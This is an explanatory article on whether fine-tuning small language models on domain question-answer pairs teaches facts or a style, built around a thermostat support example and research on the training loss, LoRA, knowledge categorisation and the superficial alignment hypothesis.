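# Does fine-tuning a small language model on domain questions and answers teach it facts or a style?

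## What fine-tuning on a small set of questions and answers does

Fine-tuning means training an already trained language model further on a smaller set of examples. To build a question-answering assistant, people often start with a small instruction-tuned model, which has roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network, also called weights) and which its developer has already trained to follow requests and hold a conversation. They then write a few hundred or a few thousand question-answer pairs about one field and train the model on them, expecting it to answer from that material. Researchers disagree about what the model learns. It may learn the facts in the pairs, mostly the style of the answers, or a habit of answering every question, even when it lacks the information to do so.

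As a running example, suppose a company sells a wireless thermostat. Its domain corpus is a small collection made up of the manual, release notes and old support tickets. Staff use this corpus to write 1,000 question-answer pairs. The model is Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, from Alibaba's Qwen team, which has 1.54 billion parameters according to *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026). One question is how long the batteries last, and its answer is "Happy to help! The batteries last about nine months." All 1,000 answers open with the same cheerful greeting.

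### What the training loss rewards

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights so that the tokens of the written answer become more probable, given the question and the part of the answer that comes before them. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, state this as maximising a sum of log-probabilities over all answer tokens. Flip the sign and take the average, and the result is the loss that training drives down:

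loss = −(1/N) × Σ log P(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

N is the number of answer tokens in the training set. If the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.02 where it appears in the battery answer, that token's loss is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. If it then gives "months" a probability of 0.9, the loss for that token is about 0.1.

The training loss usually excludes the question's tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the model should learn to write the reply, and that training it to predict the user's question wastes effort and can make it memorise prompts. In practice, a mask multiplies each answer token's loss by one and each question token's loss by zero, as in *MathShikkha* (2026), a study of small models on Bangla mathematics problems. The question still affects training because the probability of every answer token depends on it, but the thermostat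 model only practises going from this question to this answer, not the reverse.

One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. With batches of 16, training on 1,000 pairs updates the weights 63 times per epoch. The number of epochs varies between studies. Heimann and Jacob (2026), in *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains*, trained for three, while Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, trained for ten. Ten epochs on the thermostat pairs would show the model the battery life ten times, in the same words each time.

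### Why the loss cannot tell a fact from a greeting

The battery answer has eleven tokens, counting each word and punctuation mark as one, and only "nine" carries the fact. If the untrained model also gives "Happy" a probability of 0.02, because it normally opens its replies some other way, the two tokens have the same loss and affect the model's training equally. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that the derivative of the loss with respect to the correct token's score is the token's current probability minus one. This is −0.98 for both "Happy" and "nine", because the formula doesn't take into account a token's role in the answer.

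The greeting is repeated far more often than any one fact. It occurs in all 1,000 answers, so one epoch trains the model to produce it 1,000 times, while "nine months" may appear only once. The model should therefore become nearly certain of the greeting early on. After that, the greeting's loss is close to zero and it has little effect on training, so the facts make up a larger share of what remains to be learned. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) reports this order in Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained on 16,000 short questions, half of which it could already answer. The model learned the answer format within one or two epochs and the new facts afterwards. A short run and a long run on the same pairs can therefore support opposite conclusions about what fine-tuning teaches.

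A model can also learn a style without any particular token spelling it out. *InstructReplay* (2026) trained three instruction-tuned models on 9,600 domain question-answer pairs. The answers averaged about 30 tokens, and none contained an instruction to be brief. Before training, the models' replies to general instructions averaged about 340 tokens. Afterwards, the models tended to give terse, direct answers on general tasks too. In one example, a model replied in a single sentence and ignored an instruction to write in lowercase.

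Heimann and Jacob studied fine-tuning on housing law, where each training answer comes with a statute citation and some standard prose. Citation strings take up 81% of the loss weight and the answers themselves 5%. The researchers built a set of 1,176 facts for which Qwen3.5-9B-Base had no confident answer, and scored the model before and after ordinary fine-tuning. On the jurisdictions in the training data, its accuracy at picking the right citation from ten candidates rose from 58% to 98.8%. It improved much less on the answers, from 0.560 to 0.652 on a ranking score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

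The team then changed only the weights in the loss, so that answers, citations and prose each got an equal share. The score on the answers rose to 0.760 and citation recall stayed at 98.3%. Meta's Llama 3.1-8B showed the same pattern, scoring 0.507 before training, 0.630 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.748 with equal shares. These models are five or six times the size of the thermostat model, and legal citations are unusually long compared with the text that surrounds most answers. Equal weight also doesn't mean equal influence on training, because a token the model already predicts well has very little effect whatever its weight. Even so, with the same facts and the same model, the amount of factual learning varied considerably with how the loss was weighted. What a company's model learns will therefore depend partly on how much of the text in its answers is something other than the facts.

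### LoRA: training a small addition to the model

Full fine-tuning allows all 1.54 billion weights to change. Many small projects use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead, which leaves the original weights frozen and trains a small addition beside them. A transformer, the network design behind these models, consists largely of weight matrices in two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers transform it at each position. For each matrix W that the trainer chooses to adapt, LoRA substitutes

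W + (a/r)BA

Here W turns d_in numbers into d_out numbers. A reduces the d_in inputs to r numbers, where the rank r is small, and B expands those to d_out outputs. The fixed constant a scales the addition. Hu and colleagues start A at random values and B at zero, so BA is zero and training begins from exactly the original model. After training, the addition can be merged into W, so the finished model runs no slower than before.

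The trained matrices make up the adapter. For one adapted matrix, they hold r(d_in + d_out) parameters. *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (Hui, Yang and colleagues, 2024) lists the dimensions of the 1.5B Qwen2.5 design. One of the model's MLP matrices turns 1,536 numbers into 8,960, so it has 1,536 × 8,960 = 13,762,560 weights. A rank-16 adapter for that matrix has 16 × (1,536 + 8,960) = 167,936 parameters, about 1.2% as many. For the whole model, *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) gives 1.15 million parameters for a rank-1 adapter on every linear layer. A rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many, about 18.5 million, which is also about 1.2% of the model.

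LoRA changes which parameters are trained but not the training objective. Hu and colleagues write the same sum of log-probabilities for full fine-tuning and LoRA, though LoRA has far fewer trainable parameters. The same pair of matrices has to encode both the greeting and the battery life, and no part of the adapter is set aside for either.

LoRA set-ups can differ greatly between studies. Hu and colleagues adapted only attention matrices. Pletenev and colleagues adapted only the three MLP matrices in each layer, at rank 1 with a = 2. Heimann and Jacob used rank 128 with a = 256. The scaling factor a/r is 2 in both later studies, but the rank is 128 times higher in the second. How much an adapter can store depends on its rank and on where it is placed in the model, so a result from one set-up may not hold for another.

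### Four meanings of "grounded"

The thermostat company will want its model's answers to be grounded, meaning that their content comes from the domain material and can be checked against it. But people use "grounded" in at least four senses, and answers can be grounded in one sense without being grounded in the others.

The least demanding test of whether a model has learned a fact is whether it repeats its trained answer. For example, it should reply "nine months" when asked the battery question as written. Pletenev and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct this way, deliberately including the training questions in the test set and searching each response for the expected answer. After training on 500 facts new to it, the model got every one right, and after 3,000 it got 98% right. That is impressive for a rank-1 adapter, but it shows recall on questions the model had already seen.

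Customers will not phrase their questions the way the staff did. To answer "I put new batteries in last January, when will they run out?", the model has to use the nine months, not just recite them. Being able to do this is the second meaning, and it does not follow from the first. *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) studies cases where a model has memorised its training facts but cannot use them elsewhere.

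Fine-tuning leaves no link from a sentence the model writes to a page in the corpus, so it doesn't help a reader find the passage in the manual that supports an answer. The company could include page references in its training answers, and the model would probably learn to produce them, but they would be weak evidence that the cited page supports the answer. Heimann and Jacob's model recalled citations almost perfectly, but its grasp of the law those citations referred to was modest.

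Ordinary accuracy can hide the problem, as a real case close to the running example shows. *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models* (2026) examined a model fine-tuned on questions about Lamini, a company that offers pre-trained models for customers to tune. Around 80% of the model's answers were correct, but about half of those included details that the expected answer did not have. One question asked whether users can fine-tune Lamini's models on their own data. The model correctly answered yes, then added details about the computing power this can require. The addition sounds reasonable, and a reader who relies on the model to learn what Lamini's documentation says can't tell which parts of the answer come from it.

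The last meaning is that the model abstains, answering "I don't know" when a question falls outside its material. It should do this if a customer asks about a boiler that appears nowhere in the corpus, but none of the 1,000 thermostat pairs is an example of abstention. Pletenev and colleagues report that their fine-tuned model became more confident and refused to answer in only a few cases. A company that tests its model only on questions with known answers would miss this problem.

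### Sorting facts into known and unknown

A correct answer after fine-tuning is evidence of learning only if the model could not have given it before. The model will already be able to answer some of the thermostat questions. For example, its earlier training data probably included the voltage of an AA battery many times, but not the meaning of this thermostat's blinking red light.

The standard way to sort such facts is SLiCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised it for an experiment on how new facts affect old ones. Before any fine-tuning, they put each question to the model with ten different prompts. Each prompt opens with four worked question-answer examples, which show the model the expected format, so that a wrong answer is less likely to be a mere misunderstanding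 of the task. For each prompt they collect one "greedy" answer, built from the most probable token at every step, and 16 answers drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Every fact then falls into one of four classes:

| Class | Greedy answers (10) | Random draws (160) |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always correct | not needed |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes correct | not needed |
| WeaklyKnown | never correct | sometimes correct |
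| Unknown | never correct | never correct |

The sorting is relative to one model, and "Unknown" is an estimate, because a model with an independent 1% chance of being right on each random draw would miss all 160 about one time in five. Later researchers vary the procedure. Kaplan and colleagues use 20 runs with three examples each, and discard the two middle classes to compare clear cases. Pletenev and colleagues merge the middle classes into one. They built 21,036 questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never answered 14,373 of them correctly and always answered 2,732 correctly.

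A quicker check is to ask the model a sample of the questions once each before fine-tuning. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Qwen2.5-1.5B got 4.2% right on one set of 1,000 questions and 5.5% on another. Models of 7 and 8 billion parameters did about as well. This check can show that most of the facts are new to the model, but it can't show with much confidence whether any single fact is new. That would probably be enough for the thermostat company, which mainly wants to know whether training achieved anything.

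### Invention and factual forgetting

In this literature, "hallucination" refers to two different failures. One is invention, where the model answers a question that neither the training pairs nor anything it learned earlier can settle. For example, the fine-tuned thermostat model might confidently tell a customer that the thermostat is compatible with the unlisted boiler. The other is factual forgetting, where the model gets a fact wrong that it got right before fine-tuning, such as the capital of a country.

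Kaplan and colleagues use "hallucination" only for forgetting, where the model gives a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly before fine-tuning. Dang, Hu and colleagues, in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, likewise test for errors on information the model previously knew. Someone running a support desk is more likely to use the word for made-up information, as in the boiler example, and could easily mistake a measurement of forgetting for a measurement of how often the model makes things up.

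Forgetting and invention need different tests. To detect forgetting, a researcher asks the model the same questions before and after training and counts the answers that went from right to wrong. Kaplan and colleagues do this with HighlyKnown facts that they keep out of the training set. The model once answered every question in that test reliably, so the test cannot detect invention. To detect invention, the researcher asks questions that the model has no basis for answering and counts how often it answers anyway. A third kind of error is failing to learn a fact, as when the model says the batteries last six months after ten epochs of being trained to say nine.

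## The case that it mainly teaches a style

People who think fine-tuning mainly teaches a style would not be surprised if the thermostat model still gave the wrong battery life after ten epochs. On their view, a language model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning then teaches it how to present that knowledge, including how to open an answer, how long to make it and what tone to take. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes this as a dominant perspective among researchers. If this view is right, training on the company's 1,000 pairs will teach the model to greet customers cheerfully, but its answers will still come from what it already knew about thermostats in general.

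### A thousand examples

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known form of this view, the superficial alignment hypothesis. The hypothesis is that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining. Alignment, which here means training a pretrained model to respond the way users want, then teaches it which of the formats it has already seen to use with people. If so, the model has little to learn during alignment, and a small set of examples should be enough.

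To test this, the team made a model called LIMA by fine-tuning LLaMA 65B, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 1,000 prompts and responses. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts covered a wide range of subjects, but the responses were all in the style of a helpful assistant. Crowd workers then compared LIMA with commercial models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's response equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's DaVinci003. LIMA did better than a version of LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 52,000 examples.

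Training a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange answers didn't improve ChatGPT's ratings of its responses. A small amount of a different kind of data did help. LIMA's 1,000 training examples were all single exchanges, and the model often failed to follow longer conversations. Adding 30 sample conversations raised the share of excellent replies from 45.2% to 76.1% and cut failures from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46. Thirty conversations can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so it presumably had most of that ability already.

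This is good evidence that a little training can bring out what a model knows, but much weaker evidence that training can't add to that knowledge. The crowd workers chose the response they preferred, which is not the same as checking it for errors, and nobody tested whether LIMA had picked up facts from its 1,000 answers.

### Copying ChatGPT's manner without its knowledge

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, did test facts. Many developers were then fine-tuning open models on ChatGPT's answers, hoping to match it cheaply. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 1.5B and LLaMA 7B and 13B on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output that people had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated roughly 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal or better.

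The team then scored the LLaMA models on Natural Questions, a benchmark of short factual questions on which ChatGPT gets 31%:

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 20% |
| Broad ChatGPT dialogues | 10% | 15% |
| 6,000 short factual questions and answers | 22% | 27% |

Training on the broad dialogues made the models worse at factual questions, even though crowd workers rated them as highly as ChatGPT. Their style came to match ChatGPT's almost completely. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned model also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained model did 81% of the time. A second ChatGPT answer to the same prompt did 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

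In the last row of the table, training on 6,000 question-answer pairs raised the factual score by five to seven points. This gain is consistent with the style view because the models can't have learned most of the tested answers from those pairs. Gudibande and colleagues didn't train on the benchmark's own questions, but had ChatGPT write similar ones with answers a few words long. They explain the gain by saying that fine-tuning trains a model to extract knowledge it already has.

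Another, simpler cause is probably the benchmark's scoring. It gives credit only for an exact match, so a model that has learned to reply in three words will outscore a chatty one that knows just as much. This could also explain part of the drop to 10% and 15%, which the researchers attribute to a tension between conversational training data and the benchmark. A factual score can evidently move several points in either direction without any change in what the model knows, so it is risky to treat a modest rise or fall as proof that fine-tuning taught or destroyed facts.

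### Which tokens change

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) compared tuned models with their untuned originals, token by token, to find where fine-tuning changes an answer. At most positions, both models ranked the same token first. The differences were mainly in stylistic words, such as transitions and safety disclaimers, and were larger early in a response.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, applied the method to LoRA and full fine-tuning separately. They trained five models, from 1.3 to 70 billion parameters, on general and medical instruction data. The tuned model first writes a response, taking its most probable token at every step. At each position, the researchers give the untuned model the instruction and the response so far, and check where it ranks the token the tuned model chose. The token is "unshifted" if it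 ranks first, "marginal" if second or third, and "shifted" if lower. They also compute the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities, which is zero when the probabilities are identical and grows as they differ.

If fine-tuning mainly teaches a style, the thermostat model's answer should have a shifted token at "Happy" and few after it. Given "Happy to help! The batteries last about", the untuned model would finish the sentence, whether or not its answer was correct.

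Ghosh and colleagues found roughly this pattern with LoRA. For Llama-2 7B, the divergence averaged a little under 0.5 over the first 5% of each sentence and under 0.2 over the rest, whether they trained on 1,000 examples or 52,000. The shifted tokens were mostly words such as "However" and "typically". Going from 1,000 examples to 52,000 or 326,000 made no significant difference to GPT-4's ratings of the answers, including those for factual accuracy. On medical questions, Llama-2 models given LoRA training on 1,000 general examples got better ratings than models fully fine-tuned on 52,000 medical ones.

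Full fine-tuning changed the model's output far more than LoRA did. The divergence for Llama-2 7B was 1.08 at the start of sentences and between 0.59 and 0.74 after that, and the shifts affected every kind of word. Experts marked phrases that were false or irrelevant and looked for their origin in the training data. They traced 87% of 1,000 such phrases from fully fine-tuned models to the training set, against 13.9% of 500 phrases from LoRA models. Asked for the longest word in English, one fully fine-tuned model answered "Hooptown U.S.A.", which a training example gives as a nickname of Spokane, Washington, in connection with the world's largest basketball tournament.

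Ghosh and colleagues take this as a reason not to change a model's knowledge. However, it is odd evidence that fine-tuning teaches only style, because the model had clearly stored "Hooptown" from its training data but attached the name to the wrong question. For someone who wants correct answers, that may be no better than learning nothing, but it is a different failure and might have a different remedy.

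The LoRA result has weaknesses too. The team reports one learning rate (which sets the size of each weight update) for all its models. LoRA usually needs a considerably higher rate than full fine-tuning, so the LoRA models may have learned less of everything. Averaging also hides facts, because the battery life is a single token, and a model that had learned both it and the greeting would still show most of its change at the start. The general test prompts were mostly about things that pretraining covers, and Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for a specific domain might add knowledge.

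Their work also shows that style can affect accuracy. They had GPT-4 shorten LIMA's long, thorough answers, then fully fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on each version and asked four experts to compare the two models' responses. In 32.5% of cases, the model trained on long answers extended its reply with made-up facts and the other did not. In another 18%, it got the core facts wrong and the other did not. A company could probably get fewer made-up facts by writing shorter training answers, without changing the facts in them.

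### How many bits fine-tuning adds

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the debate has suffered from vague terms such as "knowledge" and "format". They put a length in bits in their place. For a task T and a target score δ:

C(T, δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

C(T, δ | θ) = the same, when the program can also use a model's weights θ

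A program that had to score 90% on school mathematics problems without a language model would need to read English, plan a solution and do the sums, so it would presumably be very long. With a language model, it might need only a prompt and a few examples. The hypothesis is then that many useful tasks require a long program without the model but only a short one with it. The researchers set no threshold for "short", and instead plot the score a program can reach against its length.

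No general procedure can find the shortest program, so the team builds short programs and treats their lengths as upper limits on the shortest length. Each program contains a compressed prompt, the weights of an adapter, or compressed training examples on which it fine-tunes the model before answering. A program's length includes the script and its data, but not the model or the standard Python libraries.

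On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the pretrained models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on their own. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), most of which were the script, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. With 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, the model reached 78.4%. Pretraining, by comparison, used terabytes of data.

Smaller models needed longer programs. The pretrained SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, roughly the size of the model. But the version that its developers had already trained to follow instructions scored higher, and programs longer than about 10,000 bits barely improved its score. This may be partly because its developers had included GSM8K's training problems in its training data. Still, anyone who starts from an instruction-tuned model, as the thermostat company does, probably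 has little general skill left to gain.

New facts are different because pretraining can't have supplied them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues note that when the whole task is to output one fixed string, the task's complexity under their definition is the length of the string's shortest description. If the model's weights contain no information about the string, having the model doesn't shorten the program needed to output it.

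If each of the company's spare parts has a random eight-digit number, there are 100 million possibilities, so storing each number takes log₂(100,000,000), or about 26.6 bits, however good the model is. A thousand of them take about 3.3 kilobytes, plus the information needed to match each number to its question. The battery life takes less, 5.6 bits, which is the untuned model's loss of 3.9 on "nine" converted from natural logarithms.

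This gives the style view a better argument than it had in 2023. A model learns a greeting once and uses it in every answer, whereas each arbitrary fact requires it to store more information, and pretraining doesn't reduce that amount. Training therefore can't teach a model facts that are neither in the training set nor deducible from what the model already knows. But facts take up little room. By the same arithmetic, 151 kilobytes would hold about 45,000 of those part numbers, ignoring the questions. A small update isn't necessarily a stylistic one, and the 151-kilobyte result doesn't rule out teaching a model a few thousand new facts.

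### What is left after the superficial part

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They define superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates them to one another. To isolate this knowledge, they froze everything in the untuned Llama-2 models except the output layer, the last matrix in the network, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token. They then trained that layer to imitate Llama-2-Chat, Meta's aligned version.

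| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, untuned | 3.7% | 34% |
| with new output layer only | 14.0% | 66% |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 23.0% | 68% |
| Llama-2 13B, untuned | 6.6% | 23% |
| with new output layer only | 22.6% | 55% |
| Llama-2-Chat 13B | 32.4% | 71% |

The new output layer removed toxic and unsafe responses as completely as full alignment did. It recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models give truthful answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment is largely but not wholly superficial, and they attribute the remainder to reasoning and the use of context. In one example, the model with the new output layer sets out a bakery bill step by step, just as the chat model does, but adds 204, 160 and 330 to get 894 instead of 694.

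Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that there is no reason to confine "superficial" to the output layer. When they trained only that layer of Olmo3-7B, the programs were long and the scores were low, while other methods reached higher scores with fewer bits. This is a fair objection to Chen and colleagues' definition, but it also shows how much the hypothesis has changed since 2023, when it was about style and format. The 2026 version is about the size of the program, so a small adapter that fixes a model's addition could count as superficial, though few people would call addition a style.

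The TruthfulQA results may matter more than the others to a company that wants to teach a model its own facts. The 7B model's score rose by 32 points while every layer below the output stayed frozen. Most of that gain must come from better use of what the model already knew, but a company that only compared scores before and after could easily mistake it for learned facts.

### Performance that keeps rising

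Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance often keeps improving after the first few fine-tuning examples. If fine-tuning only teaches a format, performance should level off by then. They fine-tuned Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral models on between 100 and 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following and questions that take several steps to answer. Accuracy rose in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each case, so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor.

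They then sorted the wrong answers to mathematics and multi-step questions by type of error. Formatting errors mostly stopped falling after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling. They also showed how misleading preference ratings can be. Llama-3 8B scored 14.7% on GSM8K after training on LIMA's 1,000 examples, and 46.5% after training on 1,000 mathematics problems. When GPT-4o judged the same two models' responses, it preferred the LIMA-trained model 84.4% of the time and the mathematics-trained model 0.24% of the time. This result considerably weakens LIMA's own evidence, which consists largely of preference ratings.

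Supporters have two replies. The first is that Vergara-Browne and colleagues' definition includes the target score, so a model can need very little information to do a task well and much more to do it perfectly. The second is that reasoning skill need not come from supervised examples. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), a study of the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2-1B, found that a minimal set of examples teaching only the form of an answer was enough for fine-tuning. The model's reasoning then improved during reinforcement learning, in which it practises on problems and gets a reward for correct results.

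Neither reply is really about facts, and neither is the power law, since better arithmetic is a skill. The curve for factual questions is quite different. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained five Llama-2 and Llama-3 models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on questions about places. The models did best after only 240 examples, or 30 weight updates, and did up to 14% worse with 1,920 examples. The team could also undo up to 90% of the weight changes without reducing accuracy, and sometimes this improved it.

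The style view explains this well, because on that view the model needs only a few updates to learn the form of the answer, and the rest are wasted or harmful. But the accuracy figures come from questions outside the training set, and the models saw each training fact only once. Ye and colleagues show that learning some facts about places doesn't help a model with others, which is unsurprising. To test whether a model can learn the facts it trains on, one would need to repeat those facts more often and ask about them directly.

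Raghavendra and colleagues ran a test of that kind, and its result is the hardest of these to reconcile with the style view. They collected 100 news events from after March 2023, when Llama-3 8B's pretraining data ends. For each event they wrote a direct question, such as which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and a two-step question, such as who that artist's father is. They trained the model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response, and kept the two-step questions for testing.

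| Llama-3 8B | Direct questions correct | Two-step questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 8 | 12 |
| after training on the events | 65 | 37 |
| Tuned on older multi-step questions | 32 | 27 |
| after training on the events | 81 | 55 |

The model was trained on the direct questions, so its scores on them afterwards show only recall. The two-step questions were new to it, and the number it answered correctly rose from 12 to 37, or from 27 to 55 if it had been trained on multi-step questions beforehand. Answering them required facts from the fine-tuning data, so a change of style can't explain much of the rise.

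The third row supports the case for style. Practice on older questions, which contained none of the news, raised the direct score from 8 to 32. Either the model had already come across some of these events or it became better at guessing. About a third of the full climb from 8 to 81 therefore came from learning how to answer, not from new facts. The researchers also had to use the base model. Most companies would start from a model like Llama-3 8B Instruct, but its developers had trained it so firmly to decline questions about later events that fine-tuning it on the news worked poorly.

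## The case that it teaches facts

Llama-3 8B could hardly have improved so much on two-step news questions unless fine-tuning had taught it some of the news. Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) go further in *From Style to Facts* and argue that teaching a style and teaching a fact differ only in degree. In their example, a model might learn to write in British English, then to write as if it were British, then to act like an athlete playing for England at the World Cup, and then to act as if England had won the 2025 World Cup. The last step in effect teaches it a claim about the world. If there is no sharp boundary between style and fact, something else must explain why fine-tuning tends to succeed at teaching styles and fail at teaching facts.

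### Two experiments with opposite results

Zhao and colleagues began with one clear success and one clear failure, both using LoRA on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model. For the success, they rewrote 1,500 short chats in ten tones, such as sarcastic and melancholic, and trained a separate model for each tone on 500 to 700 chats. They then gave another model ten replies to a new prompt, one in each tone, and asked it to match each reply to its tone. It got 96.3% right, compared with about 10% for guessing.

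In the case that failed, researchers trained Gemini on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, a period after its original training data ended, and then gave it exam questions. One asked what heat index weather stations recorded in Iba, in the Philippines, on April 28, 2024. Gemini answered 11% of the questions correctly.

The two experiments differ in much more than style and fact, so this result supports the style view less strongly than it seems to. The team estimates that a tone amounts to about five bits of information, while the articles contain hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were also trained and tested in chats, whereas the news models were trained on articles and tested with questions. Any of these differences could have caused the gap.

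### Separating the causes

To find out which ones matter, the team trained nearly 700 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, and varied five things:

| What varied | Options |
|---|---|
| Number of facts | 20, 200 or about 4,000 |
| Kind of fact | numerical, categorical or emotional |
| Subject | a real thing, a fictional one, or a character for the model to play |
| Training format | question-answer pairs, longer conversations, role play, articles, or worked reasoning |
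| Test | direct questions, casual questions, role play, filling a gap in an article, finishing an article, or reasoning |

The researchers invented pairs of contradictory facts. In one pair, a fictional Swiss referee showed either 317 or 305 yellow cards in his career. The model trained on one version, chosen at random, so it couldn't have learned the answer beforehand. Each set of 20 facts had about 200,000 characters of training text regardless of format, enough for 777 question-answer pairs or 100 articles. The researchers kept only test questions that a model could answer when given the facts in its prompt.

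The subject of the facts made little difference, while the format, the kind of fact and the number of facts all had much clearer effects. Gemini learned facts about a character it was to play, such as a park ranger, about as well as it learned facts about a plant or a politician. This counts against the view that fine-tuning is good for shaping a model's own persona and bad for everything else. The comparison isn't perfect, because the facts about characters always came as role play.

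### Question-answer pairs teach more than articles

With 20 facts to learn, Gemini did best when it trained on question-answer pairs and was tested with direct questions, with accuracy above 90% in the best cases. Training on pairs was also close to the best choice for every other test except reasoning. Training on articles gave relatively poor results throughout, especially on direct questions. Even at filling gaps in articles, models trained on pairs did better than models trained on articles.

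Zhao and colleagues suspect that a model has trouble retrieving a fact that appeared only in the middle of a long text. Whatever the cause, the result largely explains the 11% on the Wikipedia test, where the training text was all articles.

The same ordering holds for smaller open models. In *Rethinking LoRA Memory Through the Lens of KV Cache Compression*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a separate adapter for each of 40 documents, half of them long stories and half patient records. They then asked questions without supplying the document and scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how closely an answer's word sequence matches the expected one. Adapters trained on question-answer pairs scored about 0.19 to 0.26, while those trained on the document's own text did about as well as no adapter. These scores are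 low in absolute terms, and the comparison is less even than Zhao and colleagues' because each 64-word passage yielded four question-answer pairs but only one piece of plain text.

In *Data Doping or True Intelligence?*, Jan, Ali and colleagues (2025) compared question-answer pairs with three other training formats: filling in a key detail blanked out of a sentence, translating a sentence from French into English, and converting a sentence into JSON, a structured data format. They collected 126 facts about seven recent events, such as the 2024 Olympics, and wrote one training example per fact in each format. The test questions asked for the same facts in new words, sharing only essential names with the training questions.

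| Model | Before training | Question-answer pairs | Blanks | JSON | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2% | 61% | 40% | 29% | 12% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 5% | 56% | 35% | 25% | 20% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 16% | 49% | 36% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8% | 45% | 40% | 23% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 38% | 28% | 20% | 13% |

Jan and colleagues explain the pattern by how much comprehension each exercise demands. A simpler explanation is the training loss. When a model translates a French sentence about battery life, the prompt already contains the word for "nine", so the model might give "nine" a probability of 0.95 before it has learned the fact. The derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit would then be −0.05, compared with −0.98 when the model has to produce the number unaided, so training on the translation does little to store the fact. The JSON exercise also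 has the fact in its prompt, while the fill-in-the-blank exercises and the questions leave it out.

One comparison by Zuo and colleagues supports this reading. When they included the source passage in the training prompts, the adapters scored only 0.11 to 0.13 when tested without it. A company that wants its model to answer questions without the manual in the prompt should therefore leave the manual out of the training prompts too.

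Training on documents first can still help. In *Inject, Align, Recover*, Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on 11,000 to 14,000 question-answer pairs from two document collections, then tested them on new questions about the same documents. Training on the pairs alone raised accuracy by 4 to 24 points in all eight combinations of model and collection. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 11.2% to 35.5% on one collection. Some of that rise may come from greater skill at answering questions, as it did when Llama-3 8B was trained on old questions before being tested on questions about the news.

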